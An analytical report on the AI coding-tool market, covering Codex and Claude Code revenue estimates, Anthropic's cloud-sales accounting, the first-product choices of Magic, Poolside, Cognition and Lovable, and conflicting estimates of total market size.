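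Codex had about 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*. A figure of about 20 million circulated for August, but it is hard to trace to a first-hand source. If both figures are right, the number of weekly users quadrupled in two months. That is possible because OpenAI can promote Codex to ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, and 20 million is only about 2% of them. CostHawk's own data show Codex use declining during May, but they cover only developers who track their spending with CostHawk.

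A weekly count is stricter than Microsoft's count of Copilot users, but it still measures users rather than buyers. OpenAI has also been moving Codex closer to its general office products, so some of the newer users may not be programmers.

For revenue there is Sacra's estimate that Codex was earning $1 billion on an annualised basis in January 2026, when Claude Code was somewhere above that. Estimating Codex's revenue is even harder than estimating Claude Code's, because people buy ChatGPT for so many other reasons. With 20 million weekly users, the answer depends almost entirely on two assumptions:

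| Users who pay $20 a month | Share of the fee credited to Codex | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 million | 100% | $4.8 billion |
| All 20 million | 25% | $1.2 billion |
| Half | 25% | $0.6 billion |

These sums exclude the more expensive plans and whatever employers pay for tokens, which may well be the larger part. They also exclude the main benefit of bundling, which is keeping subscribers who would otherwise cancel. A programmer who keeps a ChatGPT subscription because of Codex is worth the full $20 to OpenAI, while one who would have kept it anyway brings in nothing extra and adds to computing costs. Only OpenAI could tell the two apart, by comparing how often Codex users and other subscribers cancel.

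OpenAI has competed with Anthropic on price as well as on distribution. Sacra reports that in one week of August, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. The ranking doesn't show that developers spent more on Luna than on Opus, because a cheap model can process far more tokens for the same money.

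### The dispute over cloud sales

OpenAI has complained that Anthropic's revenue looks too large compared with its own because Anthropic books cloud sales gross. OpenAI books some of its cloud sales net. Before the S-1 filing, Futurum Group raised the same issue about Claude Code's figures. It warned investors that the figures were not directly comparable with those of most public software companies, and it expected the S-1 to resolve the question.

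Anthropic's filing keeps the gross method, which in effect treats Anthropic as the principal in these sales and the cloud provider as only a go-between. There is a reasonable case for this, since Anthropic makes the model, but also one against it, since the customer's contract, bill and data are often with the cloud provider.

Figures in the filing put an upper limit on the size of the disagreement. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of first-half revenue, or $7.8 billion. The providers' fees are part of Anthropic's sales and marketing expense, which was $3.8 billion in the same period and also includes advertising, staff and computing for free users. Net booking would therefore have lowered first-half revenue of $16.3 billion by less than $3.8 billion, leaving more than $12.5 billion. If the providers keep 20% of marketplace revenue, an invented figure, the reduction would be about $1.6 billion,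 or 10% of first-half revenue.

The choice between gross and net booking has little effect on Anthropic's growth rate. Sales through cloud providers made up 47% of revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, so net booking would have lowered revenue in both periods by nearly the same proportion. Claude Code would also stay ahead of Codex. If cloud providers accounted for the same share of Claude Code's sales as of Anthropic's other sales, net booking would lower Claude Code's February 2026 run-rate from $2.5 billion to about $2.3 billion, still more than twice Sacra's January estimate for Codex.

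## Magic, Poolside, Cognition and Lovable: choosing a first product

Anthropic and OpenAI could try a coding agent cheaply because they already had models, customers and money. A startup has none of these and can usually afford only one serious product, so its first choice matters a great deal. Founders have defended their choices on two different grounds.

One reason to choose a first product is evidence that people will pay for it. When Anysphere and Exafunction turned to coding in 2022, they knew people paid for AI coding tools because GitHub was already selling Copilot. The risk is that a competitor has the customers, so a newcomer must offer something better or cheaper.

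The other is technical potential, or what a product could be worth if models improve enough to make it work. A program that did a programmer's whole job would be worth far more than one that finished lines of code, but in 2022 no model could do that job. A founder who starts early risks running out of money before the models are good enough. If the models improve in time, a larger firm may still release the product first.

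### A worked example

Expected value is the payoff multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a founder is choosing between a product that people already buy and one that nobody has sold before. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Chance of buyers | Chance it works | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven product | 90% | 80% | $50 million | $36 million |
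| Unproven product, hopeful view | 40% | 30% | $1 billion | $120 million |
| Unproven product, cautious view | 30% | 10% | $1 billion | $30 million |

The unproven product's expected value is more than three times the proven product's under the hopeful assumptions and slightly lower under the cautious ones. Most of that difference comes from the chance that the unproven product works. If only the chance of buyers falls, from 40% to 30%, its expected value is still $90 million. If only the chance of working falls, from 30% to 10%, its expected value drops to $40 million, barely more than the proven product's. With a 40% chance of buyers, the two products have the same expected value when the unproven one has a 9% chance of working.

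So the founder has to know whether that chance is nearer 30% or 9%, which requires a forecast about AI research. Errors in estimating the proven product's chance of success matter much less, because it would be worth only $50 million even if success were certain.

Under the optimistic assumptions, the unproven product loses its advantage if there is a 70% chance that a larger company takes the whole market first.

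The table also leaves out the cost of building each product. In the hopeful view, the unproven product has an advantage of $84 million, so it is the worse choice if it costs $90 million more to build. For a company that trains its own models, $90 million is a small sum.

Investors can bear this risk more easily than founders, who have only one bet. Even on the hopeful view, the unproven product succeeds only 12% of the time, but an investor with 20 such bets would have a 92% chance of at least one success if the bets were independent. They aren't quite independent, since they all depend on models improving.

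### Magic: coding as the road to general AI

Eric Steinberger started Magic in 2022 to build an AI software engineer. In *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, one of Magic's investors, he called coding "the MVP of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, and an MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that a startup can release. He reasoned that an AI that could do the work of Magic's own engineers could build its successors, and those could do everything else.

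Steinberger insisted on training Magic's own models. He argued that a company selling access to a model could double the price of the next version, launch its own product and undercut every customer that had built on it. The application itself is so simple that a few people could write it with a startup's first small investment, so it gives no protection. Cursor's later troubles with Claude Code support much of this argument. He also believed that applications would never capture the value, which looks less sound now that SpaceX has paid $60 billion in shares for Cursor.

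Steinberger did take market size into account. He said investors would fund a new coding model because the potential reward was so large, but would no longer fund an email assistant. He acknowledged that if the training failed, "the GPU is run and the money is gone". He was betting that AGI would cost much less than $100 billion, so that a company with enough money could compete with one that had far more.

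Steinberger didn't want to sell anything less capable than a colleague, though he expected that Magic would probably have to. His interviewer mentioned that the newest agents solved about 14% of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Steinberger doubted that even 80% or 90% would be enough. Below about 99%, he said, a person still has to review the code, which makes it a different kind of product. Programmers were already paying for tools whose output they had to check, so his preference went against the market evidence.

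Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) reported that the company had raised $515 million and had 23 employees, or about $22 million per employee. At the worked example's optimistic 12% chance of success, success would have to be worth more than $4.3 billion to justify that investment.

Magic's main result was a model that could take in 100 million tokens at once, or about 10 million lines of code. The company tested it with pairs of random strings, in which the second string of one pair was the first of another. The model had to follow a chain of up to six such links, so it could not succeed just by spotting what looked out of place. It made no errors with up to 32 million tokens and was right 85–95% of the time at 100 million. Sequoia's interviewer said this test led the firm to invest.

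Recalling random strings does not show that a model can write software, however. Magic admitted that its prototype, which was far smaller than the leading models, was not yet good enough at code, though the prototype did add a password-strength meter to an existing open-source program without help. Magic wanted customers to be able to spend $100 and ten minutes on a problem and reliably get a finished pull request for a whole feature.

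Anthropic released Claude Code six months later. At the average cost Zhu and colleagues found, $100 would have paid for about a hundred requests. Larger firms came close to Magic's goal, at a lower price, before Magic had a product to sell.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) explains part of the delay. Early attempts to train larger models kept failing in many ways, so the team had to rebuild its methods from scratch. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. With the new methods, Magic's model matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, using about a fiftieth of the computing. Magic put the cost at roughly $0.5 million.

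A larger version, which cost about $4 million, then had a short period of further training on mathematics and solved 72% of a set of competition problems. The Chinese model Kimi K3 solved 75%, Anthropic's Claude 5.1 98% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 100%. These rivals had presumably had far more further training, so Magic may still close the gap. But four years after its founding, the company was still looking forward to "releasing the thing". It has published no revenue figure, and customer retention can't be measured until it releases a model.

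### Poolside: the same bet with customers

*Poolside AI*, a company profile, says that Jason Warner, GitHub's former chief technology officer, and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in April 2023. They too trained their own models, and presented software development as the first broad skill in which AI would match people, on the way to AGI. According to LabIndex, a site that tracks AI labs, Poolside rewards its models in training for code that a computer can verify.

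Unlike Magic, Poolside looked for customers early. According to Sacra, Poolside sells to organisations with more than 5,000 developers, and its engineers set the system up with the customer's staff before full use. The software has access controls and records who did what. Poolside also excludes code under licences that might oblige a customer to publish its own programs. Banks and defence contractors want such guarantees and often can't send code to an outside server. Kite had received dozens of enquiries of this kind by 2017, which was some evidence of demand but not of what these buyers would pay.

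Poolside raised $500 million in October 2024 at a valuation of about $3 billion. A year later it was seeking $2 billion more and planning Project Horizon, a data centre campus in Texas that would draw two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. The computing company CoreWeave was to be the main tenant for 15 years. According to LabIndex, Poolside fell behind schedule, CoreWeave abandoned the lease, and the funding round collapsed in early April 2026.

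*Poolside AI* still lists that $2 billion as money raised, so its figure of $50 million for Poolside's 2025 revenue also calls for caution. If that figure is right, the $12 billion valuation Poolside sought was 240 times its revenue, so it depended almost entirely on what the company's models might become.

Poolside lets anyone download its two coding models, Laguna M.1 and XS.2, and use them commercially. It reports that M.1 solves 49.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The company can still charge for installing and adapting the models, but customers can now do that work themselves or hire someone else. Poolside has published no retention figure.

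Poolside ran into trouble over a cost not included in the worked example. Its models improved and it had some buyers, but its plan also required a campus that used a lot of power, a tenant, and $2 billion in funding. The funding fell through when the tenant withdrew.

### Cognition: selling an agent before it worked well

Cognition (2026) says the company started in January 2024 because "the world needs far more software than it can build", which is a claim about need rather than what anyone would pay. Two months later it announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. It later conceded that Devin did some tasks very well at launch but was mostly "a very junior engineer".

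Cognition launched Devin, the kind of product Steinberger would not have launched. It sold little at first, with ARR of only $1 million six months after launch.

| Date | Run-rate or ARR | Funding round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 million | – | – |
| June 2025 | $73 million | – | – |
| September 2025 | – | $400 million | $10.2 billion |
| May 2026 | $492 million | over $1 billion | $26 billion |
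| September 2026 | nearly $900 million | over $2 billion | $48 billion |
| December 2026 | over $1.4 billion | over $3 billion | $78 billion |

The figures for the last three rounds come from Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) and *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and from Cognition (2026). The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* gives a run-rate of $37 million for May 2025, half the ARR that Cognition reports for June. Either sales doubled in a few weeks or the two numbers measure different things.

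Part of Cognition's later growth came from buying Windsurf, which had ARR of $82 million. By December 2026, Cognition's ARR had grown 19-fold from Devin's $73 million, or ninefold from the combined $155 million. Cognition had started from technical potential, but in its second year the purchase also gave it a product with a proven market. Windsurf was a code editor, a kind of product that programmers had been paying for since 2022.

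Devin sales grew quickly when the models improved. Cognition said in May 2026 that use by large companies had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year, and that cloud agents had gone "from niche to mainstream". That fits Willison's view that the models released in November 2025 made agents reliable enough for daily work. Cognition had launched about 20 months before those models came out, a wait that investors can fund, whereas Kite's founder thought he had been more than ten years too early.

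Cognition has raised more than $6 billion in 2026 alone, according to Rojas (2026) in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*. Earlier rounds bring the total above $7.5 billion, about five times its run-rate. Investors valued the company at 53 to 56 times run-rate in all three of the year's rounds. SpaceX paid about 15 times run-rate for Cursor, so Cognition's investors are evidently still paying for potential.

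Cognition hasn't published its retention or margin. It said in December that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen 95% since the September round. Its run-rate revenue rose about 56% over the same period, so revenue per merged change fell by roughly a fifth. Cognition had also made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient, so the fall may just mean that it passed some of the saving on to customers. About one session in five now involves security work, such as finding vulnerabilities, so the company is already moving beyond writing features.

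### Lovable: customers who can't program

Lovable's users describe a website or application in ordinary language, and an agent builds it and puts it online. The company's stated mission, according to CommunityOne's *Lovable Turns 1*, is to let anyone make software, not only "the 1% who can code".

Lovable's actual path was less direct. The AI Corner's newsletter article *How Lovable hit $400M ARR in 14 months with 146 people*, which advises treating its numbers as approximate, traces the company to GPT Engineer, an open-source program that Anton Osika wrote as a side project in 2023. GPT Engineer collected 50,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on GitHub. Osika tried twice in 2024 to turn it into a business. The first launch attracted few new users. In the second, the AI got stuck on anything complex, users left, and heavy users cost more than they paid.

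Lovable, the third attempt, came out in November 2024, and Sacra estimates that it reached $7 million of ARR by the end of that year. The company then added revenue quickly and steadily. Anthropic had released stronger coding models that June and October, which probably account for some of the difference from the first two attempts.

| Date | ARR or run-rate | Months since previous figure | Growth |
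|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $100 million | – | – |
| November 2025 | $200 million | 4 | 100% |
| January 2026 | $300 million | 2 | 50% |
| March 2026 | $400 million | 2 | 33% |
| June 2026 | $500 million | 3 | 25% |
| September 2026 | $600 million | 3 | 20% |

Colliander (2026), in *Svenska AI-raketen passerar 600 miljoner dollar*, reports that co-founder Fabian Hedin gave the last figure at a conference. Lovable has been adding about $100 million every two to four months, so its growth rate has fallen. Cognition added more than $500 million between September and December.

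Fortune (2025) reported in December that Lovable had raised $330 million at a valuation of $6.6 billion, about 33 times the ARR it had announced the month before. In August 2026 it raised another $400 million at a valuation of $13.3 billion (Reuters, 2026). Its revenue was then close to $600 million a year (Dina, 2026), so the multiple had fallen to about 22.

Such a business may struggle to keep customers, since someone who needs one website may pay for a month and leave. Lovable said in November 2025 that its net revenue retention was above 100%. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Osika, repeats this but adds that some users experiment once and leave. Both can be true because Lovable sells extra credits as projects grow and spread to colleagues, so the customers who stay may increase their spending enough to make up for those who leave. The company hasn't published the share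 of customers who leave, which investors would need to work out how many new customers it must find each month to replace them.

Large companies may make up for some of the users who leave. Lovable says that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 now use it, though a company might be counted even if only one employee does.

Lovable's customers are paying for software that they would otherwise have hired someone to write or gone without, whereas Copilot's are paying for help with coding. Many of Lovable's customers will never read the code, so code completion would be useless to them.

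### Why both kinds of founder chose coding

Programming offers a market that already exists and also a good chance of technical progress, so founders could arrive at it by either route.

Code can be tested by running it, which makes it easier to train models on and easier to sell. A company can give its model millions of problems, run each answer and reward the ones that work, without paying a person to judge them. Buyers can run the code too. Legal opinions and marketing plans have no comparable test. But a program can pass all its tests and still be insecure or hard to change, which is why Steinberger set his standard so high.

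A great deal of public code is also available for training, much of it on GitHub. Every company can use it, so it helps the whole field without giving any one startup an advantage. Public code also makes progress harder to measure, because the answers to a test may already be in a model's training data. Magic bought private code from other startups to test its models on programs they had not been trained on.

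Developers try new tools early, and GPT Engineer became famous before it was a product. But their curiosity is weak evidence that they will pay, as Kite had already found and Osika's first two launches confirmed.

An employer who spends $150,000 a year on a developer pays $12,500 a month, so a $200 monthly subscription to a coding assistant pays for itself if it saves about two and a half hours in a 160-hour month. Kite's problem was that managers couldn't turn the saved hours into money. Lovable's customers have an easier calculation because they compare its price with the cost of hiring a developer.

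Founders of software companies are usually programmers, so they can judge a coding tool by using it. Anysphere's founders lacked that advantage when they tried to build for mechanical engineers.

### Did market proof predict success?

The table sets these four companies beside the four startups described earlier.

| Company | Chose its product | Did people already pay for one like it? | Outcome by late 2026 |
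|---|---|---|---|
| Kite | 2014 | No | Closed |
| Tabnine | 2018 | No | Sold, reportedly for tens of millions of dollars |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | 2022 | Yes | Sold for $60 billion in shares |
| Exafunction (Windsurf) | 2022 | Yes | Founders hired by Google, product sold to Cognition |
| Magic | 2022 | Not for an AI engineer | No model released |
| Poolside | 2023 | For assistants, not for an AI engineer | Large funding round collapsed |
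| Cognition | 2024 | For assistants, not for an agent | Run-rate over $1.4 billion |
| Lovable | 2024 | Not among people who can't program | Run-rate over $600 million |

If market proof means that people already pay for the same product, it predicts very little about whether a company will succeed. Of the two companies that had it, one did extremely well, while the other had very negative margins and was eventually split in two. Two of the six companies without it now have large and growing sales.

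If a proven market means only that people pay for some kind of help with coding, every company that started after June 2022 had one. Kite and Tabnine didn't, and they did worst of the companies whose outcomes are settled. This looks more like a pattern, but the start dates could explain it equally well, because the later companies also had better models. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of better models from the effect of a proven market.

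Among the unproven bets, whether a company trained its own models seems to matter more. Cognition and Lovable relied mainly on models that other firms had trained, so they benefited from improvements no matter who made them. Magic and Poolside had to make the improvements themselves. Steinberger was right that models would soon be able to do much of an engineer's work, but that was not enough for his company to profit, because other companies' models got there first. In the terms of the worked example, the chance that someone's model will work can be high even when the chance that your own will is low.

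Cognition and Lovable have found buyers, but it is too early to call either a financial success. Renting models cuts into margins, as it did at Cursor, and neither company has disclosed how much revenue it keeps after paying for them.

Any such comparison is also limited because failures are hard to find. Companies announce revenue when it is rising, and investors interview founders whose companies they have backed. Most startups that tried to sell a coding agent in 2023 and ran out of money left no farewell post like Kite's.

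This distorts the picture of one strategy more than the other. Suppose 100 startups build the proven product from the worked example, 100 build the unproven one under the hopeful view, and the press covers every success but only one failure in ten.

| | Real successes | Failures in the press | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven product | 72 of 100 | about 3 | 96% |
| Unproven product | 12 of 100 | about 9 | 58% |

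In published stories, the proven product looks a third better than it is and the unproven one looks almost five times better, so a founder who learns from those stories will overrate bold bets much more than cautious ones.

The stories also change after a success. Lovable's anniversary message presents the company as the result of one simple belief and leaves out the two failed launches. If Osika had stopped after the second, GPT Engineer would now be an old GitHub project with many stars, and nobody would count it as a failed attempt to sell software to people who can't program.

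## How large the market is

The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates in its annual report on AI in business, *2026* (2026), that companies were spending on AI coding tools at a rate of $34.0 billion a year in September 2026. *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, a summary for buyers from the research firm Gartner, puts the market at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year as of April. Five months of growth can't explain a gap that wide. Most sellers don't publish what they earn from coding, so estimators have to decide which products belong to the market, guess at the revenue of private companies, and choose between a year's spending and a run-rate.

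### How Menlo builds its figure

Menlo's earlier report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), estimates that companies spent $550 million on AI coding tools in 2024 and $4.0 billion in 2025. Of the $4.0 billion, $2.3 billion went to code completion and $1.7 billion to agents and to app builders such as Lovable.

An outside research firm surveyed 495 US decision-makers for Menlo's report between 7 and 25 November 2025, all at companies that already used AI. A survey like this can show how buyers divide their budgets but can't produce a market total by itself, so Menlo combined the answers with a model that estimated each seller's revenue from public information and press reports. For a company like Cursor, that means the same announced and leaked run-rates that everyone else uses. The total leaves out chips, cloud providers' charges for running models, and AI features built into existing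 software.

For the 2026 report, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers between 8 and 26 September (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*). They oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending, or about $10 million each (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) reports that respondents' spending was on average 4.7 times the previous year's, but the median was only 2.2 times. When a few buyers spend much more than the rest, the average depends on who happens to answer. One extra respondent with a $200 million budget would raise the $10 million average by about 5%.

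Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe that the coding market is huge and that Anthropic leads it. It discloses its investments with asterisks, which in the 2025 report also appear on four of the firms it lists as examples of coding tools. Despite this conflict of interest, at least one outside figure is compatible with Menlo's estimate. Menlo attributes $24.0 billion to Claude Code and Codex together. Sacra puts Claude Code at $16–19 billion in late 2026, which would leave $5–8 billion for Codex.

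It is also unclear whether the $34.0 billion covers the United States or the world. The survey covered only US buyers, and *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026), a comparison of published estimates, treats Menlo's 2025 total as US spending. 岳 calls the 2026 total global. The global reading is more likely. Sacra's figure for Claude Code is worldwide, so if Menlo's $24.0 billion were US spending alone, the two products' worldwide revenue would have to be far higher than outsiders think.

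### Gartner's narrower market

Gartner gives no sample or method for its $9.8–11.0 billion figure. It says the category includes coding assistants, code editors built around AI, agents that run in a terminal, and platforms for managing agents.

Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant* (2026) reports that Gartner used to rank sellers of "AI code assistants" but now ranks sellers of "enterprise AI coding agents". Under the old definition, Gartner estimated the market at $3.0–3.5 billion for 2025, according to *IDC and the AI Coding Tools Market*, a secondary source. Some of the threefold rise by April therefore comes from the change in what Gartner counts.

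Spotlight's *Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises Gartner's rules for the ranking. Gartner excludes products, such as Lovable, that mainly build applications from a prompt and hide the code from the user. It also excludes tools that mainly review code, and any seller with fewer than 500 paying customers and less than $25 million of revenue. Gartner may not have applied the same exclusions to its estimate of the market's size, but it would be odd if the ranking and the estimate covered different sets of companies.

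| | Amount | Period | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | $4.0 billion | 2025 | Completion, agents and app builders | 495 US buyers and a model of sellers' revenue |
| Gartner | $9.8–11.0 billion | April 2026, annualised | Assistants, editors and agents for large employers | Not stated |
| Menlo Ventures | $34.0 billion | September 2026, annualised | All coding tools, including app builders | Nearly 400 US buyers and a model of sellers' revenue |

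The product run-rates in earlier sections offer a rough check on Gartner's estimate. In April and May 2026 they came to about $8 billion for Claude Code, $3 billion for Cursor, $1 billion each for Copilot and Codex, and half a billion for Cognition, or $13.5 billion in all. But Gartner focuses on large employers, and businesses supplied a little over half of Claude Code's revenue and perhaps two-thirds of Cursor's. Without individual customers, the total falls to $8–9 billion. Gartner's range lies between the two totals, about where an estimate of employers' spending should be.

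Anthropic's revenue run-rate grew about 2.3-fold between April and the third quarter. If the whole coding market grew that fast, Gartner's midpoint of $10.4 billion would have become about $24 billion by September, still $10 billion short of Menlo's figure. App builders account for part of the difference. Menlo describes the market as enterprise spending, but it also seems to count what individuals pay for Claude Code and Codex, because $24.0 billion is hard to reach from employers alone.

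Other firms' estimates are less useful. *IDC and the AI Coding Tools Market* lists $7.4 billion for 2025 from Mordor Intelligence, which uses a broader definition, and $5.5 billion for 2024 from Market.us, ten times Menlo's number for the same year. It also notes that IDC, another large research firm, publishes no separate figure for coding tools. Mordor forecast growth of about 25% a year, to $24.0 billion by 2030, but the market multiplied several times over in 2026. Menlo's estimate passed $24.0 billion within a year, though Mordor may not count the same products.

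### Inside the $34.0 billion

Almost all of the growth in Menlo's figure comes from two products.

| | 2025 | September 2026, annualised | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | $1 billion | $24.0 billion | 24-fold |
| Everyone else | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 2.9-fold |
| Total | about $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion | 7.7-fold |

The 2025 figures for "everyone else" and the total are calculated from Menlo's published growth rates. The total is $4.4 billion, about a tenth more than the $4.0 billion Menlo published earlier, so Menlo seems to have raised its 2025 estimate. Claude Code and Codex accounted for about 78% of the $29.6 billion increase.

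The rest of the market nearly tripled in the same period. Menlo presents this as evidence that independent companies can grow alongside the model makers. The revenue figures support that, but they don't measure profit. Cursor, the largest of the independents, was reported in April to be barely covering the cost of its models.

Rojas lists Cursor, Cognition, Factory and app builders such as Lovable as the leaders of this group. Cursor's latest estimated run-rate was $4 billion, Cognition's was nearly $0.9 billion in September, and Lovable's was $0.6 billion. These three account for $5.5 billion of the $10.1 billion. Much of the remainder must belong to companies too small or too private to have published figures, so nobody outside Menlo can check that part of the estimate.

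### Does Copilot fit?

Menlo calls the coding category 96% AI-native, meaning that companies built around AI make 96% of the sales. Established software firms make the other 4%, or about $1.4 billion. Those sales must be part of the $10.1 billion, since that figure and the $24.0 billion add up to the whole market.

Copilot alone could account for all of the $1.4 billion. At list prices, its January subscribers would pay between $0.56 billion and $2.2 billion a year, and metering has raised its revenue since then. Google, Amazon and JetBrains also sell coding tools, and Gartner ranks all three.

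The low growth implied since 2025 is also hard to believe. Tully and colleagues estimated that startups received 71% of spending on AI for product and engineering teams. If the same split held for coding, established firms earned about $1.2 billion from coding AI in 2025, and their sales then grew by less than a fifth. But Microsoft told investors that Copilot's revenue grew by more than 60% in a single quarter, and GitHub (2026) reported overall growth above 100% in a year, without saying what had grown.

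So Menlo has probably underestimated Copilot, or counted only part of it. The error barely affects the size of the market, though it matters a great deal when comparing GitHub with startups. If established firms really earned $3 billion, the total would rise to $35.6 billion and the AI-native share would fall to about 92%.

The AI-native share also depends on how Menlo classifies companies. SpaceX has owned Cursor since August, but Menlo evidently still counts it as AI-native, because the reported share is above the 84% that would result from reclassifying Cursor's $4 billion.

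### How much of the money goes to completion

Menlo estimated that code completion made up $2.3 billion of the $4.0 billion spent on AI coding tools in 2025, or 57.5%. This is the only published split between completion and other coding tools, and people often take it as proof that completion is a large market.

Menlo seems to have sorted whole products into one group or the other. In late 2025 Cursor's run-rate was just over $1 billion and Copilot's was probably about the same, so together they come close to Menlo's $2.3 billion for completion. Claude Code, at about $1 billion, and Lovable, Devin and Windsurf, at roughly $0.4 billion combined, come close to the other $1.7 billion. If Menlo did sort this way, the $2.3 billion includes everything that customers of editors and assistants with completion paid for chat and agents. People paid less for completion itself, and no company that sells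 it in a bundle has published the figure.

Menlo's headline findings for 2026 divide coding spending between model makers and all other sellers. Neither those findings nor 岳's summary includes an amount for code completion. Gartner now includes completion tools in its agent category. Gartner (2026) expects that by 2027 more than 65% of engineering teams that use coding agents will treat the code editor, where completion happens, as optional.

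The 2026 figures still put an upper limit on spending on completion products. Claude Code and Codex are agents, so completion has to fit inside the other $10.1 billion. Cognition and Lovable don't sell completion as their main product either, except for Cognition's Windsurf editor. Excluding both companies leaves about $8.6 billion, so products that include completion had at most about a quarter of the market. If spending on completion products stayed at $2.3 billion, their share was 7%.

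Completion's share of spending fell because agents use so many more tokens, which doesn't mean that programmers stopped using completion. GitHub includes unlimited completions in its paid Copilot plans, so a subscriber who accepts twice as many pays nothing extra, and that growth doesn't show up in spending.

### Counting the same dollar twice

In a hypothetical example, a customer pays an editor company $100 for a month of coding help. The editor company pays a model maker $70 for tokens, and the model maker pays a cloud company $40 to run the models.

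| | Revenue | Paid to a supplier | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor company | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Model maker | $70 | $40 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $40 | – | $40 |
| Total | $210 | | $100 |

The customer spent $100, but the revenues of the editor company and the model maker add up to $170, or $210 with the cloud company included. All three companies report their revenue correctly. To measure the market, an estimator can count only what the final customer pays, or add up what each company has left after paying its suppliers. Both methods give $100.

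Menlo's $34.0 billion for coding counts what buyers of coding tools pay, so it should be free of double counting. Cursor's payments to Anthropic belong in a separate category, model access sold to developers. Menlo's $176.8 billion for all AI deployment adds the categories together. Tully and colleagues estimated model makers' sales partly from how much application startups use each model, which suggests that the total counts the money Cursor spends on Claude twice, once as Cursor's revenue and again as Anthropic's.

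If the independent coding companies spent between half and nine-tenths of their $10.1 billion on other firms' models, the double count would be $5–9 billion, or only 3–5% of the $176.8 billion total.

Overlaps are much larger in the wider AI industry. Dubach added up the AI revenue that suppliers disclosed and got about $386 billion a year with chip makers and about $131 billion without them. Chip makers' revenue overlaps with that of cloud companies, which buy the chips and charge their own customers for using them. Dubach then subtracted about $11 billion that appeared in both Microsoft's and OpenAI's figures, and $7 billion for sales of Anthropic's models through cloud providers. The $7 billion is an assumption, because neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers publish the amount.

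Companies could also be spending more on AI help with programming than Menlo's figure of $34.0 billion. Some replace Cursor or Claude Code with a free, open-source agent and pay only for tokens. Sellers' revenue figures don't separate out the tokens used to write code, so an estimate built from the sales of coding products would leave out this spending.

### September's rate and the year's spending

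The $34.0 billion figure for coding tools is a run-rate, not the amount companies will have spent in 2026. The two are easy to confuse. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) treats Menlo's total for all AI as the amount companies will spend during 2026. Campus Technology warns against treating that total as money already spent.

A rough estimate for the calendar year needs a starting point. Suppose that the rate was $4.4 billion at the start of January and grew at a constant percentage to $34.0 billion at the end of September. Spending over those nine months comes to

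(34.0 − 4.4) ÷ ln(34.0 ÷ 4.4) × 0.75 ≈ 10.9

or about $10.9 billion. The last three months depend on what happens next. If the rate stays at $34.0 billion, they add $8.5 billion, for a total of $19.4 billion. If it keeps growing at the same pace, about 25% a month, they add $12.2 billion, for a total of $23 billion. So spending for the year is probably around $20 billion, some 60% of the headline figure. A higher starting point barely changes this. Beginning the year at $6 billion adds a little over $1 billion.

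The growth rate is also uncertain, because the 2025 total could be a year's spending or an annualised rate. Tully and colleagues wrote that companies "spent" the total in 2025, which sounds like a calendar-year figure, but 岳 describes Menlo's totals for every year as annualised. The $1 billion that Menlo gives for Claude Code and Codex in 2025 looks like a run-rate, since Claude Code didn't reach that level until November. If the rest of the 2025 figure is a year's spending, the 7.7-fold growth compares one year's total with the next year's peak rate. Comparing calendar years would give growth of about four- to fivefold.

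Menlo also changed what its all-AI total includes. Its 2025 report gave $37 billion, and its 2026 report gives $33 billion for the same year. The difference matches the $4.0 billion that companies spent on infrastructure for training models, which Menlo now counts separately as development. Dividing $176.8 billion by the older figure gives 4.8-fold growth instead of Menlo's 5.4-fold.

### A ceiling based on wages

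Investors often size a market from the top down. They ask what employers spend on the work that a product could do, and treat some share of it as the most that sellers could earn:

ceiling = number of developers × yearly cost of a developer × share of the work that tools replace or add

Gartner reports that 90% of engineering leaders see improvements from coding agents and that productivity rises by a net 19.3% on average. These figures appear to rest on managers' reports, which are weaker evidence than measurements of finished work.

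The value of a 19.3% productivity gain depends on how the employer uses it. If the team stays the same size, it produces 19.3% more, as if the employer had added 19.3% to its staff. To get the same output from fewer people, the employer needs 1 ÷ 1.193, or 83.8%, of the team, and saves 16.2% of the team's cost.

The number of developers and their average cost are harder to estimate, because the count depends on who is considered a developer and pay varies widely between countries. The inputs below are assumed round numbers, except for Gartner's 19.3%.

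| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers worldwide | 20 million | 25 million | 30 million |
| Average yearly cost of each | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost of developers | $0.8 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Share replaced or added | 10% | 19.3% | 50% |
| Ceiling | $80 billion | $241 billion | $900 billion |

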